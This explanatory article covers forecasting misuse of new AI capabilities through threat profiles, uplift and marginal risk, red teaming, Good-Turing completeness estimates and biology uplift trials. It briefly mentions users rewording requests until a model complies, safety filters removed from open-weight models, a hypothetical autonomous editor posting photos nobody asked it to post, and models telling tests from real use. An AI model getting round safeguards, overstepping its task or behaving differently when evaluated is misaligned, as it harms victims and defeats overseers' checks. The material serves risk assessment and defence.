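# Forecasting the misuse of new AI capabilities, and why detection after release is still needed

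## What it means to forecast misuse

Misuse forecasting means trying to work out, before an artificial intelligence (AI) system is released, how people might use it to do harm. AI developers do this work, often with help from government institutes and outside specialists. They usually assess a capability, meaning something a model or product can do, such as editing a photograph on request or running a long software task. The forecast informs decisions about whether to release the capability, to whom, and with what protections. Because forecasts are incomplete, developers also carry out post-release detection, which means looking for actual misuse through automated monitoring, investigation and outside reports.

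### Misuse, accidents and a model's own actions

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetent use.

A photo-editing feature that alters uploaded pictures according to typed instructions illustrates the distinction. A man who uploads a photograph of a former partner and asks for a nude version is misusing the feature. If a woman asks for a bluer sky and the software also distorts her grandmother's face, that is an accident. A more autonomous version of the product might be told only to tidy an album but also post the pictures publicly. The model would then have taken a harmful action that no person intended.

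In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly separate misuse from malfunctions, which include unreliable output and loss of human control, and from systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. They add that the categories overlap. Someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model complies is exploiting a malfunction, but this is still misuse because the person meant harm.

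A developer can estimate an accident rate from a sample of ordinary requests and expect it to hold fairly well after launch. Forecasters have to approach misuse differently because people who intend harm adapt by trying new wording, switching to another tool, or coming back when the next version is out.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Anderljung and Hazell call misuse a contentious and political concept and confine themselves to cases that most people would condemn. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse more broadly, to include uses that violate "laws and democratic values", such as censorship and personalised propaganda. A forecaster who uses the broader definition will have a longer list of misuses and more arguments about what belongs on it.

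### The four parts of a forecast

Suppose the photo editor is a month from launch. A useful forecast of its misuse has four parts: what the misuse will be, who will do it, how much the model will help them, and how often it will happen. The prediction that someone will abuse the editor is certainly true, but it gives the developer nothing to act on.

Editing real photographs allows kinds of misuse that generating pictures from scratch does not. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o, it listed photorealism and the ability to transform supplied images among the capabilities that posed new risks. By September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* described a model that could change a picture's setting or composition while keeping more of the original detail. Honest users want that detail kept, but it also makes forgeries more believable. Possible misuses include fake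 nudes, compromising scenes meant to ruin a reputation, and pictures for blackmail. "Harmful images" is too broad a category for a forecast, because a filter for nudity will pass a fully clothed picture that places someone at a drug deal.

Forecasting misuse includes identifying who would do it. Bengio and colleagues cite schools where pupils used "nudify" apps on their mostly female classmates. A pupil with a phone may well give up at the first refusal, while an extortionist with dozens of targets has reason to persist. Forecasters describe such cases in a threat profile, a written description of an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to a harm, and the tasks in it that the model would help with. The term comes from *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute. The extortionist has to choose a victim, obtain photographs,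 make the fake, deliver the threat and collect the money, and the photo editor helps only with making the fake.

Forecasting misuse includes estimating how much the model would help. Uplift is how much better, faster or more widely someone can do a harmful task with the model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The two can differ. A professional retoucher gets almost no uplift from the photo editor, and neither does someone who already has a nudify app. The marginal risk may still be considerable if the feature is part of a product that millions of people open every day, some of whom would never have looked for such an app.

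Part of forecasting misuse is estimating how often it will happen. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The figure shows that the harm is common, but it covers every tool on the market and gives no rate for any one product. If a product's users made ten million edits a day and one in 100,000 was an attempt at a fake nude, there would be 100 attempts a day. If that guessed rate were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true number would be 10 or 1,000, and the developer would have planned for the wrong number of human reviewers.

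Nobody knows this rate before launch. Forecasters usually rely instead on the record of a proxy model, an already released model similar enough to the new one for its history of misuse to serve as evidence. Such records are patchy. Bengio and colleagues say there is limited systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harm from AI-generated content, partly because embarrassment keeps victims from reporting it.

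### From training to wide use

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Work on misuse takes place during all of them.

| Stage | What the developer does | Work on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and curation | Gathers and cleans training material | Studies proxy models, writes the first threat profiles, filters dangerous or sexual material out of the data |
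| Pre-training | Builds a base model from the bulk of the data | Tests unfinished versions for the capabilities named in the threat profiles |
| Post-training | Refines the base model with examples and feedback | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests, measures uplift |
| System integration | Adds an interface, tools and filters | Installs further safeguards, sets a red team on the whole product |
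| Release | Opens access | Weighs the remaining risk, decides who gets access first |
| Monitoring and updates | Watches performance and fixes faults | Detects and investigates misuse, bans accounts, corrects the forecast |

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, access limits and account bans. Many safeguards depend on a classifier, an automated system that labels inputs, outputs or accounts as, for example, harmful or harmless. The photo editor might have one classifier for the uploaded picture and typed request, and another for the finished image. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless material and miss harmful material. Anderljung and Hazell found in 2023 that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

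Red teams are people or automated systems that try to find harmful uses or weak safeguards before real offenders do. They usually succeed to some degree. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. A red team that tests only the bare model can understate the danger, because much of what a product can do comes from scaffolding, the code and tools that let the model carry out many steps by itself.

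In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a few users or vetted users and widens it as evidence comes in, so some detection takes place while the developer can still change course. This plan can fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and intended to publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

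Once that happens, the developer loses most of the options in the table's last row and has to rely almost entirely on the forecast. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Users may also be able to remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could switch off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

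### From the 2018 report to routine assessment

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford of specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors. The report covers only deliberate attacks on the security of people, organisations or societies, and only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. It excludes unemployment and arms races between well-meaning parties.

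Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more attackers could carry them out against more targets. They also expected it to make new attacks possible, and to make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They worked through examples in digital, physical and political security, including voice imitation for fraud, swarms of small drones and tailored propaganda. These scenarios mostly forecast what misuse would occur and who would carry it out, but the report did not estimate how often it would happen. It also recommended that AI researchers explore red teaming, a practice borrowed from computer security, and assess risks before publishing work in areas of special concern.

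A year later, OpenAI tried something close to that. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had co-written the report, now worked on release policy there. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing as malicious uses. It also mentioned "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model nine months after the announcement.

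*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI sorted potential offenders into three tiers, from curious amateurs through moderately skilled programmers to well-funded groups such as state-sponsored teams. It monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave outside researchers access to the larger models. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. Text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and text from the next largest scored 6.72, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. This was a marginal-risk argument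 that used the company's own previous release as the baseline.

The monitoring found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but almost no one acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the announcement, and concluded that the less skilled tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They were right to be cautious about the top tier, whose activity they had little means of seeing. Forum posts are poor evidence about a state-sponsored team, and OpenAI had no usage records to check because people ran the released versions on their own machines. It is unclear from the record whether GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing or some misuse went unseen.

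The digital-rights group EFF argued in February 2019 that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished its staged release, so the delay could slow the spread of the capability but not prevent it. OpenAI offered the next model in the series, GPT-3, only through a hosted service, where it could see how customers used it.

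Assessing how a model might be misused before its release was an experiment in 2019 and is now ordinary procedure at the largest companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks from more capable models, though most such measures remain voluntary. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed system cards, which set out a model's test results, risks and safeguards, for releases as minor as the update from ChatGPT Images 2.5 to 2.6. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models now often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

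### How much can a developer foresee?

Anderljung and Hazell did not expect any pre-release assessment to be complete, because people can put a general-purpose system to uses that its makers struggle to imagine. They concluded that monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use. Misuse has continued as assessment has spread. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compiles incident records from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development through August 2026, rates misuse and crime as an area with many incidents and rapid growth. Such counts also rise when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, and they do not show how many of the incidents forecasters had already listed.

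Detection works from real cases, but it begins only after someone has tried to do harm, and often after they have succeeded. Banning an account does little for the person whose fake nude is already going round a school. With a biological weapon, waiting for the first case would be indefensible. Forecasting comes early enough to prevent harm, but it relies on imagination, tests and the history of older models. A mistaken forecast keeps a useful tool from people who would not have misused it.

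Bengio and colleagues describe a similar bind for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. OpenAI now puts more weight on learning from each release than it did in 2019. People still disagree about how much a developer can foresee and how much it should leave to detection, and an answer that suits a hosted photo editor may be wrong for a model that anyone can download.

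## Listing the ways a new capability could be misused

A developer can plan only for the misuses that someone has thought of, so forecasting starts with a list. NIST describes how to write one in Objective 1 of its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, writes threat profiles, and rates each for likelihood and impact. The guidelines are voluntary and still a draft. NIST invited comments on the second version until 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the status since then as "processing consultation".

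### From capabilities to ratings

NIST recommends that developers begin before they build the model. They have nothing to test at that point, so the evidence has to come from proxy models, preferably ones that many people have used and studied. The developer should find out how often these models have been misused, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards have worked. If a less capable model already presents a risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one. The developer should also record how the planned model will differ from its proxies and how uncertain this makes the forecast. If the forecast is very uncertain, NIST suggests testing more often during development and planning more safeguards.

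Proxy models are poor evidence about a capability that none of them had. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the AI industry group Frontier Model Forum, gives operating a computer as an example of such a capability. A model that gains one may need a separate assessment even if it looks weaker than its predecessors on standard tests. For the photo editor, the obvious proxy is an older image generator, whose record would probably contain many invented scenes but few altered photographs of people the user knows. NIST's partial remedy is to let experts experiment freely with an unfinished version of the model.

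The developer then writes threat profiles, and one capability may need several. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state would use in different ways. NIST also asks the developer to record how it chose its profiles and why it considers their coverage adequate, and to have a plan for adding new ones.

AI companies call much the same exercise threat modelling. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the process for cyberattacks. Teams lay out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and write down what they assume about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. They then look for bottlenecks, the hardest steps for the attacker, because help with these matters more than help with something any attacker can already do. The Forum also advises teams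 to match each threat model to tests of the relevant capabilities, and to revise it as reports of real attacks come in.

NIST's procedure works forward from the model's capabilities to a harm, while the Frontier Model Forum's typically works back from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, to the help an attacker would need. The Forum's procedure draws on precedents like NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017. Working backwards suits rare disasters, but it is unlikely to identify misuse by a pupil with a photo editor. The Forum also acknowledges that company frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss the most skilled ones. It leaves open how to count small amounts of help to many novices.

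The last step is to rate each profile. NIST asks developers to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, based on factors including how many people might attempt it, how motivated they are, and what other obstacles they face. The rating should cover only the marginal risk. The developer should also check its past ratings of proxy models against what users of those models later did.

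It is less clear how to arrive at the ratings. In 2024, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, commented on NIST's first draft and asked for guidance on how developers should make and check such estimates. The second draft has a new appendix on measuring misuse risk, but the practice that covers rating still sets no scale and recommends both numbers and descriptions "if possible".

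There is some evidence that people disagree widely when they rate harms. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that helps people building AI applications foresee harms, and a trial of it with 42 Google staff. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the 989 harms the participants listed, with three raters for each harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. They saw who would suffer each harm and how, along with details of the AI feature. A threat profile would also give them the actor and the chain of tasks, which might improve agreement, but a developer would be unwise to rely on one person's rating.

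### A worked example

The table gives three threat profiles for a one-click version of the photo editor, before the developer adds any safeguards. The ratings are illustrative judgements.

| Actor | Chain of tasks | The model's part | Existing alternatives | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate | Find a photo, make a fake nude, pass it round the school | Makes the fake | "Nudify" apps | Likelihood high, impact high, marginal risk high |
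| Extortionist with dozens of targets | Choose victims, collect photos, make fakes, send threats, collect money | Makes the fakes | "Nudify" apps, open-weight image models | Likelihood medium, impact very high, marginal risk low |
| Customer who wants a false refund | Buy goods, photograph them, add damage to the picture, file a claim | Adds the damage | Ordinary editing software, which takes some skill | Likelihood high, impact low per case, marginal risk medium |

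The extortionist does the most harm to each victim but poses the lowest marginal risk, because he would install other software if he had to, while the pupil might not bother. A developer with time to work on only one of these profiles would probably start with the pupil.

These ratings depend on outside conditions as well as the product. If app stores removed every "nudify" app, the editor's marginal risk would rise even if its code stayed the same. NIST therefore recommends updating the estimates when outside conditions change.

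The refund cheat needs different countermeasures. A request to add a crack to a mug is harmless, and no classifier looking at the finished picture could tell a fraud from a joke. The retailer is better placed to notice because it sees the refund claim. This profile would probably fall outside NIST's draft, which covers serious risks to public safety and national security, although it includes intimate images made without consent among them. A developer that followed the draft strictly might therefore leave petty fraud off its list.

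### Where the entries come from

Developers do tend to leave fraud out of their lists of risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the template unfilled. The completed sections yielded 2,863 distinct risks. They compared these with 967 risks that researchers had described and 869 real incidents, mostly known from news reports.

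The developers wrote mainly about technical problems such as bias and model limitations. Researchers gave more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for less than 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but both groups under-reported them. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. News reports are a skewed sample, since a deepfake of a politician gets more coverage than a model that performs badly on a rare dialect. Publishers on Hugging Face also range from individuals to large companies, so the result may not hold for a laboratory with a dedicated misuse team.

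An obvious correction is to search past incidents for ones that could happen again with the new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) automated this search in *RiskLens*. They gathered 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products, and had a language model describe each by eight features, including the type of technology, the intended users and the kind of output. To compare a product with an incident, their system adds up weighted points for matching features and for similarity between the two descriptions, then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. By default it shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents.

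A language model preferred the system's recommendations to those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products from the following 20 months. Both results measure whether an incident looks relevant to a product. Nobody checked whether a similar incident later happened with that product, which a forecaster would want to know.

Incident records also grow quickly. Tang and colleagues' first collection, which ended in October 2024, held 346 incidents, and they added 1,688 over the next 20 months. A list based on the first collection would have used only about a sixth of the cases now available. An incident search also cannot find a misuse that has no precedent, although an incident from another field can sometimes suggest one. For example, faked expense receipts might lead someone to think of faked damage to a mug.

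Subject experts can reason about misuses that have not happened yet. They know which steps are difficult and which supposed dangers are fanciful, but they are less reliable at judging how likely each misuse is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, warns that its participants had no track record as forecasters and answered only about their own areas, where they may be especially worried. It also cites research in which experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven forecasting record did. It therefore makes sense to use experts to list possible misuses but to treat their ratings with more caution. NIST notes that a company may lack access to the necessary experts on some subjects, such as biological weapons.

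Red teams find misuses by trying things out. Much red teaming has a fixed target. NIST's recommendations for it, later in the draft, call for a clearly defined task and a measure of success because the purpose is to test whether safeguards work. To discover new misuses, the developer has to leave the goal open and let people explore the product. A tester who starts by removing a stranger from a holiday photo may notice that the editor also removes the watermark from a professional photographer's picture, a misuse that no document would have told them to look for.

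But law and ethics limit how closely testers can imitate offenders. NIST points out that a realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical if it involves making intimate images or harming real people. A red team can show that the editor will produce a convincing fake, but it has to imagine the threat, the victim's response and the payment. Outsiders also often cannot tell what a red team tried. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) cites a review which found that non-disclosure agreements generally hide red-teaming practices.

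People who could be harmed know things that none of these specialists do. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of the European Union to write short stories, set five years in the future, about generative AI causing problems in the news. They analysed 119 stories by news consumers, content creators and technology developers. All three groups wrote about job losses and inaccurate reporting. Only the news consumers wrote about mental harm and growing tired of the media, only the content creators about the blurring of journalism and advertising, and only the technology developers about hacking. Each group had only 35 to 43 writers, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The participants were also mostly white and well educated, so we can learn little from the study about the groups that online abuse harms most.

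Two other studies support this. *Particip-AI* (2024) found that harms named by ordinary users complemented those in expert assessments. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), which analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, was motivated by the concern that researchers' definitions of risk may not match what users find risky. Both studies are more useful for learning how harm feels than how people cause it. For example, a pupil whose classmates shared a fake nude of them can describe what followed but may not know which tool made it.

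### What crowds and language models add

Interviewing affected people takes time, and several research groups have tried to get a similar range of ideas from paid crowds or language models. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built AHA!, a system that draws up a grid. The rows list people an AI product might affect, and the columns list ways it might go wrong. Each cell becomes an unfinished sentence, roughly "you may be harmed because". For five imaginary products, such as a tool that screens job applicants, 98 online workers and the language model GPT-3 wrote 4,113 completions in total. Only 7% were nonsense or described no harm.

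The crowd and the model found about the same number of kinds of harm. For software that looks for toxic language in employees' emails, the crowd came up with an average of 13.7 kinds for each affected group and GPT-3 with 14.1. Together they found 19.2, so each found about five that the other missed. The combined set contained twice as many completions, so asking either source twice would have produced some of the gain. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the balance between crowd and model may be quite different now.

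A more serious drawback of AHA! for misuse forecasting is that Buçinca and colleagues designed it for products that malfunction, and they note that malicious uses are a separate source of harm. In pilot tests, when they did not specify how anyone would use the product's predictions, both the crowd and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses instead of harmful consequences. The researchers treated this as a fault and changed their wording to specify the use. Someone drawing up threat profiles could leave the use unspecified to elicit problematic uses.

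*Farsight* comes closer, because it shows suggested misuses in a separate tab. The tool shows news of related incidents and has a language model propose uses, affected people and harms. Before using the tool, most of the 42 participants began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them thought about how people would use the feature, including scammers and hackers. Participants listed about four more harms with the tool than with a written guide. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, but agreement between the ratings was so low that a small difference would have been hard to detect.

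An AI assistant helps teams list risks less than people might expect. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. Teams discussing a companion chatbot produced 48% more ideas with the assistant, counting benefits, risks and remedies together, but only 20% more risks (96 against 80). For a system that allocates donor kidneys, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and those without it listed 42. The risks people thought of more often concerned society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about the model's capabilities. One participant said their team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short.

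Some generated scenarios add no new entries to the list. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompts a language model to write a story of about 300 words, with characters and a plot, about an impact that the researcher has already chosen. Such a story can make an existing entry more vivid and reveal missing steps in its chain of tasks.

Most of these studies measure how many harms people list or how plausible the harms look to a rater, and do not track products after release to see which harms occurred. They give reasonable support for combining sources, since each source finds harms that others miss, but much weaker support for any particular tool. Participants in two of the studies wanted to think for themselves before seeing machine suggestions. A sensible order would be for the team to write its own list, then search past incidents, consult experts and affected people, and use a language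 model to look for gaps. Reviewing the result also takes work, and several of the practitioners whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed feared that the tool would only replace thinking up harms with sorting through hundreds of them.

### Judging whether the list is complete

No test can prove that a list is complete, but a developer can look for signs that it is not. One sign is an empty cell in a grid of actors and capabilities. If the photo editor can change faces, backgrounds and documents, and every entry involves a face, the developer should look for ways to misuse the document editing. The developer can also ask a new source for suggestions and count how many are missing from the list. Finally, it can apply its method to an older product, using only what people knew before that product's release, and see how many of the later incidents it would have listed.

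For findings from a red team there is also a statistical estimate. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so it goes by the name Good-Turing. Suppose testers have logged 500 harmful uses of the photo editor and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of the 500 are of a kind that appears only once. The estimate is the number of these one-offs divided by the total:

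60 ÷ 500 = 0.12

The next finding has about a 12% chance of being a new kind.

To see why, we can imagine that one of the 500 findings, picked at random, had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other finding was of the same kind. This is true of 60 of the 500 findings, so its chance of being new would have been 60 in 500. The actual next finding has a very slightly lower chance, because the testers now have 500 earlier findings to match it against instead of 499.

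The estimate is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a known limit on its error for *N* independent findings. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the true chance differs from the estimate by no more than

1/*N* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*N*)

For 500 findings and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 0.23, so the true chance could be as high as 35%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points would take more than 10,000 findings. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the formula holds for every possible pattern of findings, but 12% is still a rough figure.

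Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the same fraction to decide when software is ready for release. Each report from a trial user counts as one finding and each distinct defect as a kind. They call the fraction an upper bound because on average it slightly overstates the chance of encountering an undiscovered defect, but the estimate from a single set of reports can still be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 53% of runs, so a cautious developer would add a margin.

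The calculation only works if the developer's log includes repeats. If a company pays only the first person to report each misuse, testers will stop reporting repeats, nearly every entry will be a one-off, and the estimate will approach 100%. The result also depends on how broadly the developer defines each kind of misuse. Merging fake nudes and fake drug deals into "compromising pictures" lowers the number of one-offs even though nobody has learned anything new. The estimate applies to only one version of the product, so the developer has to start again after adding a feature or loosening a filter. It also doesn't measure severity, so the 12% could consist of harmless pranks or include something worse than anything on the list.

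Above all, the estimate holds only for testers like those who produced the findings. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make this point by comparing people with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software. The same fraction measures what the next random input will hit when the tester is a fuzzer and what the next user will encounter when the testers are people. Red teamers also differ from users in their skills, motives and available time.

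Even within a red team, the average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose security professionals supplied 400 of the 500 findings and secondary-school teachers supplied 100, but 45 of the 60 findings reported only once came from the teachers. The chance that the next finding is new is then about 4% if it comes from a professional and 45% if it comes from a teacher, so the developer should recruit more teachers. The developer cannot use its log to estimate this chance for groups it never recruited, such as pupils.

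## Estimating how much a capability would help someone do harm

A list of possible misuses doesn't show how much the model would help an offender with each one. Evidence on this ranges from test scores, which the developer can collect for every new model, to records of real crimes, which may take years to accumulate.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, sort this evidence into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether the system can do the harmful thing at all, which a few experts can establish by getting it to do so once. Performance is how well the system does it compared with other methods, and measuring that takes benchmarks or experiments. Observed use is whether people use the system that way in practice. Evidence of this comes from monitoring, journalism or incident databases, and there is none for a new capability until after release.

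Researchers use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that in research on human performance it can mean any measured improvement, while in AI safety it usually means one that may create or increase a risk. The guidelines recommend stating the AI system, the alternative to it, the outcome and the population. For the photo editor, a developer might measure how many teenagers can make a believable altered picture in ten minutes with the editor, and how many can with free phone apps.

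### What each kind of evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, a prominent benchmark in biology, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry it out from start to finish.

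The questions are hard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which the respondent has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues, scored about 22%.

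A benchmark score shows how well a model answers questions phrased by an expert. It cannot measure uplift directly, because nobody in the test is trying to use the answers. Low scores used to be more informative than high ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that biology benchmarks could help companies rule out risks as long as models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks.

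Benchmarks can also be tidier than real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, partly because older tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers. These may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that laboratory staff see every day.

Expert probing is more flexible, because specialists can follow up on whatever the model gets right. One success proves that a misuse is possible, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt, an extra tool or a few more attempts might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, so that a developer treats a misuse as plausible if the model narrowly fails and later improvements could make it succeed. If the model still fails after testers train it specifically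 for the task, the developer has better grounds for reassurance. However, experts don't represent beginners well in tests of how much a model would help them, because experts notice wrong answers and know what to ask next.

A controlled trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and gives both groups the same tasks. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their results is probably due to the model. This makes a trial the most direct way to measure uplift before release. However, it does not measure how many people would attempt the harm, and its result applies only to the population, tasks and models tested.

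Trials cost less than people often assume. METR puts the cost of the largest laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both biology benchmarks. Time is the bigger obstacle. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and companies launched four new frontier models during that time. By contrast, a developer can run an existing benchmark in the short time between training a model and releasing it.

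Only real-world data includes the choices of actual offenders. But offenders hide what they do, so the cases that investigators find may differ from those they miss. Real-world data also has no control group. Records from a banned account can show that someone asked a model for help with a fraud, but they seldom show whether the fraud would have failed without that help.

### Models passed a virology test years early

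Developers often turn to experts' predictions when they lack the time or data for a trial, and two sets of predictions about biology have since been tested. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then how that probability would change if AI reached various capabilities.

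In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

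The risk was not necessarily 1.5% after o3's result, because people's forecasts of the risk if AI passes a test may not match what they believe once it does. Someone who imagines AI passing the test in 2032 may also imagine many other advances by then, and may conclude from an early pass that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. The institute's next panel, surveyed after o3's result, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. This is only a hint of such a mismatch, because the panels and the wording differed.

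### A laboratory trial disappointed the forecasters

The next panel predicted the results of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

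Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people who did not yet know the results, including "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions. Almost everyone expected more uplift than the results showed.

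| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Much of their error was about what beginners could do without AI. They expected three in ten to succeed with the internet alone. Their medians imply that the models would add ten percentage points, and the superforecasters' medians imply eight, so the two groups disagreed far more about how beginners would do without AI than about how much AI would help. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts,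 the order stayed the same in a little over three-quarters of cases.

The result of the trial is uncertain too, because so few people finished. Two more successes among the participants with language models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The median forecasts of 27% with models and 12% without imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval.

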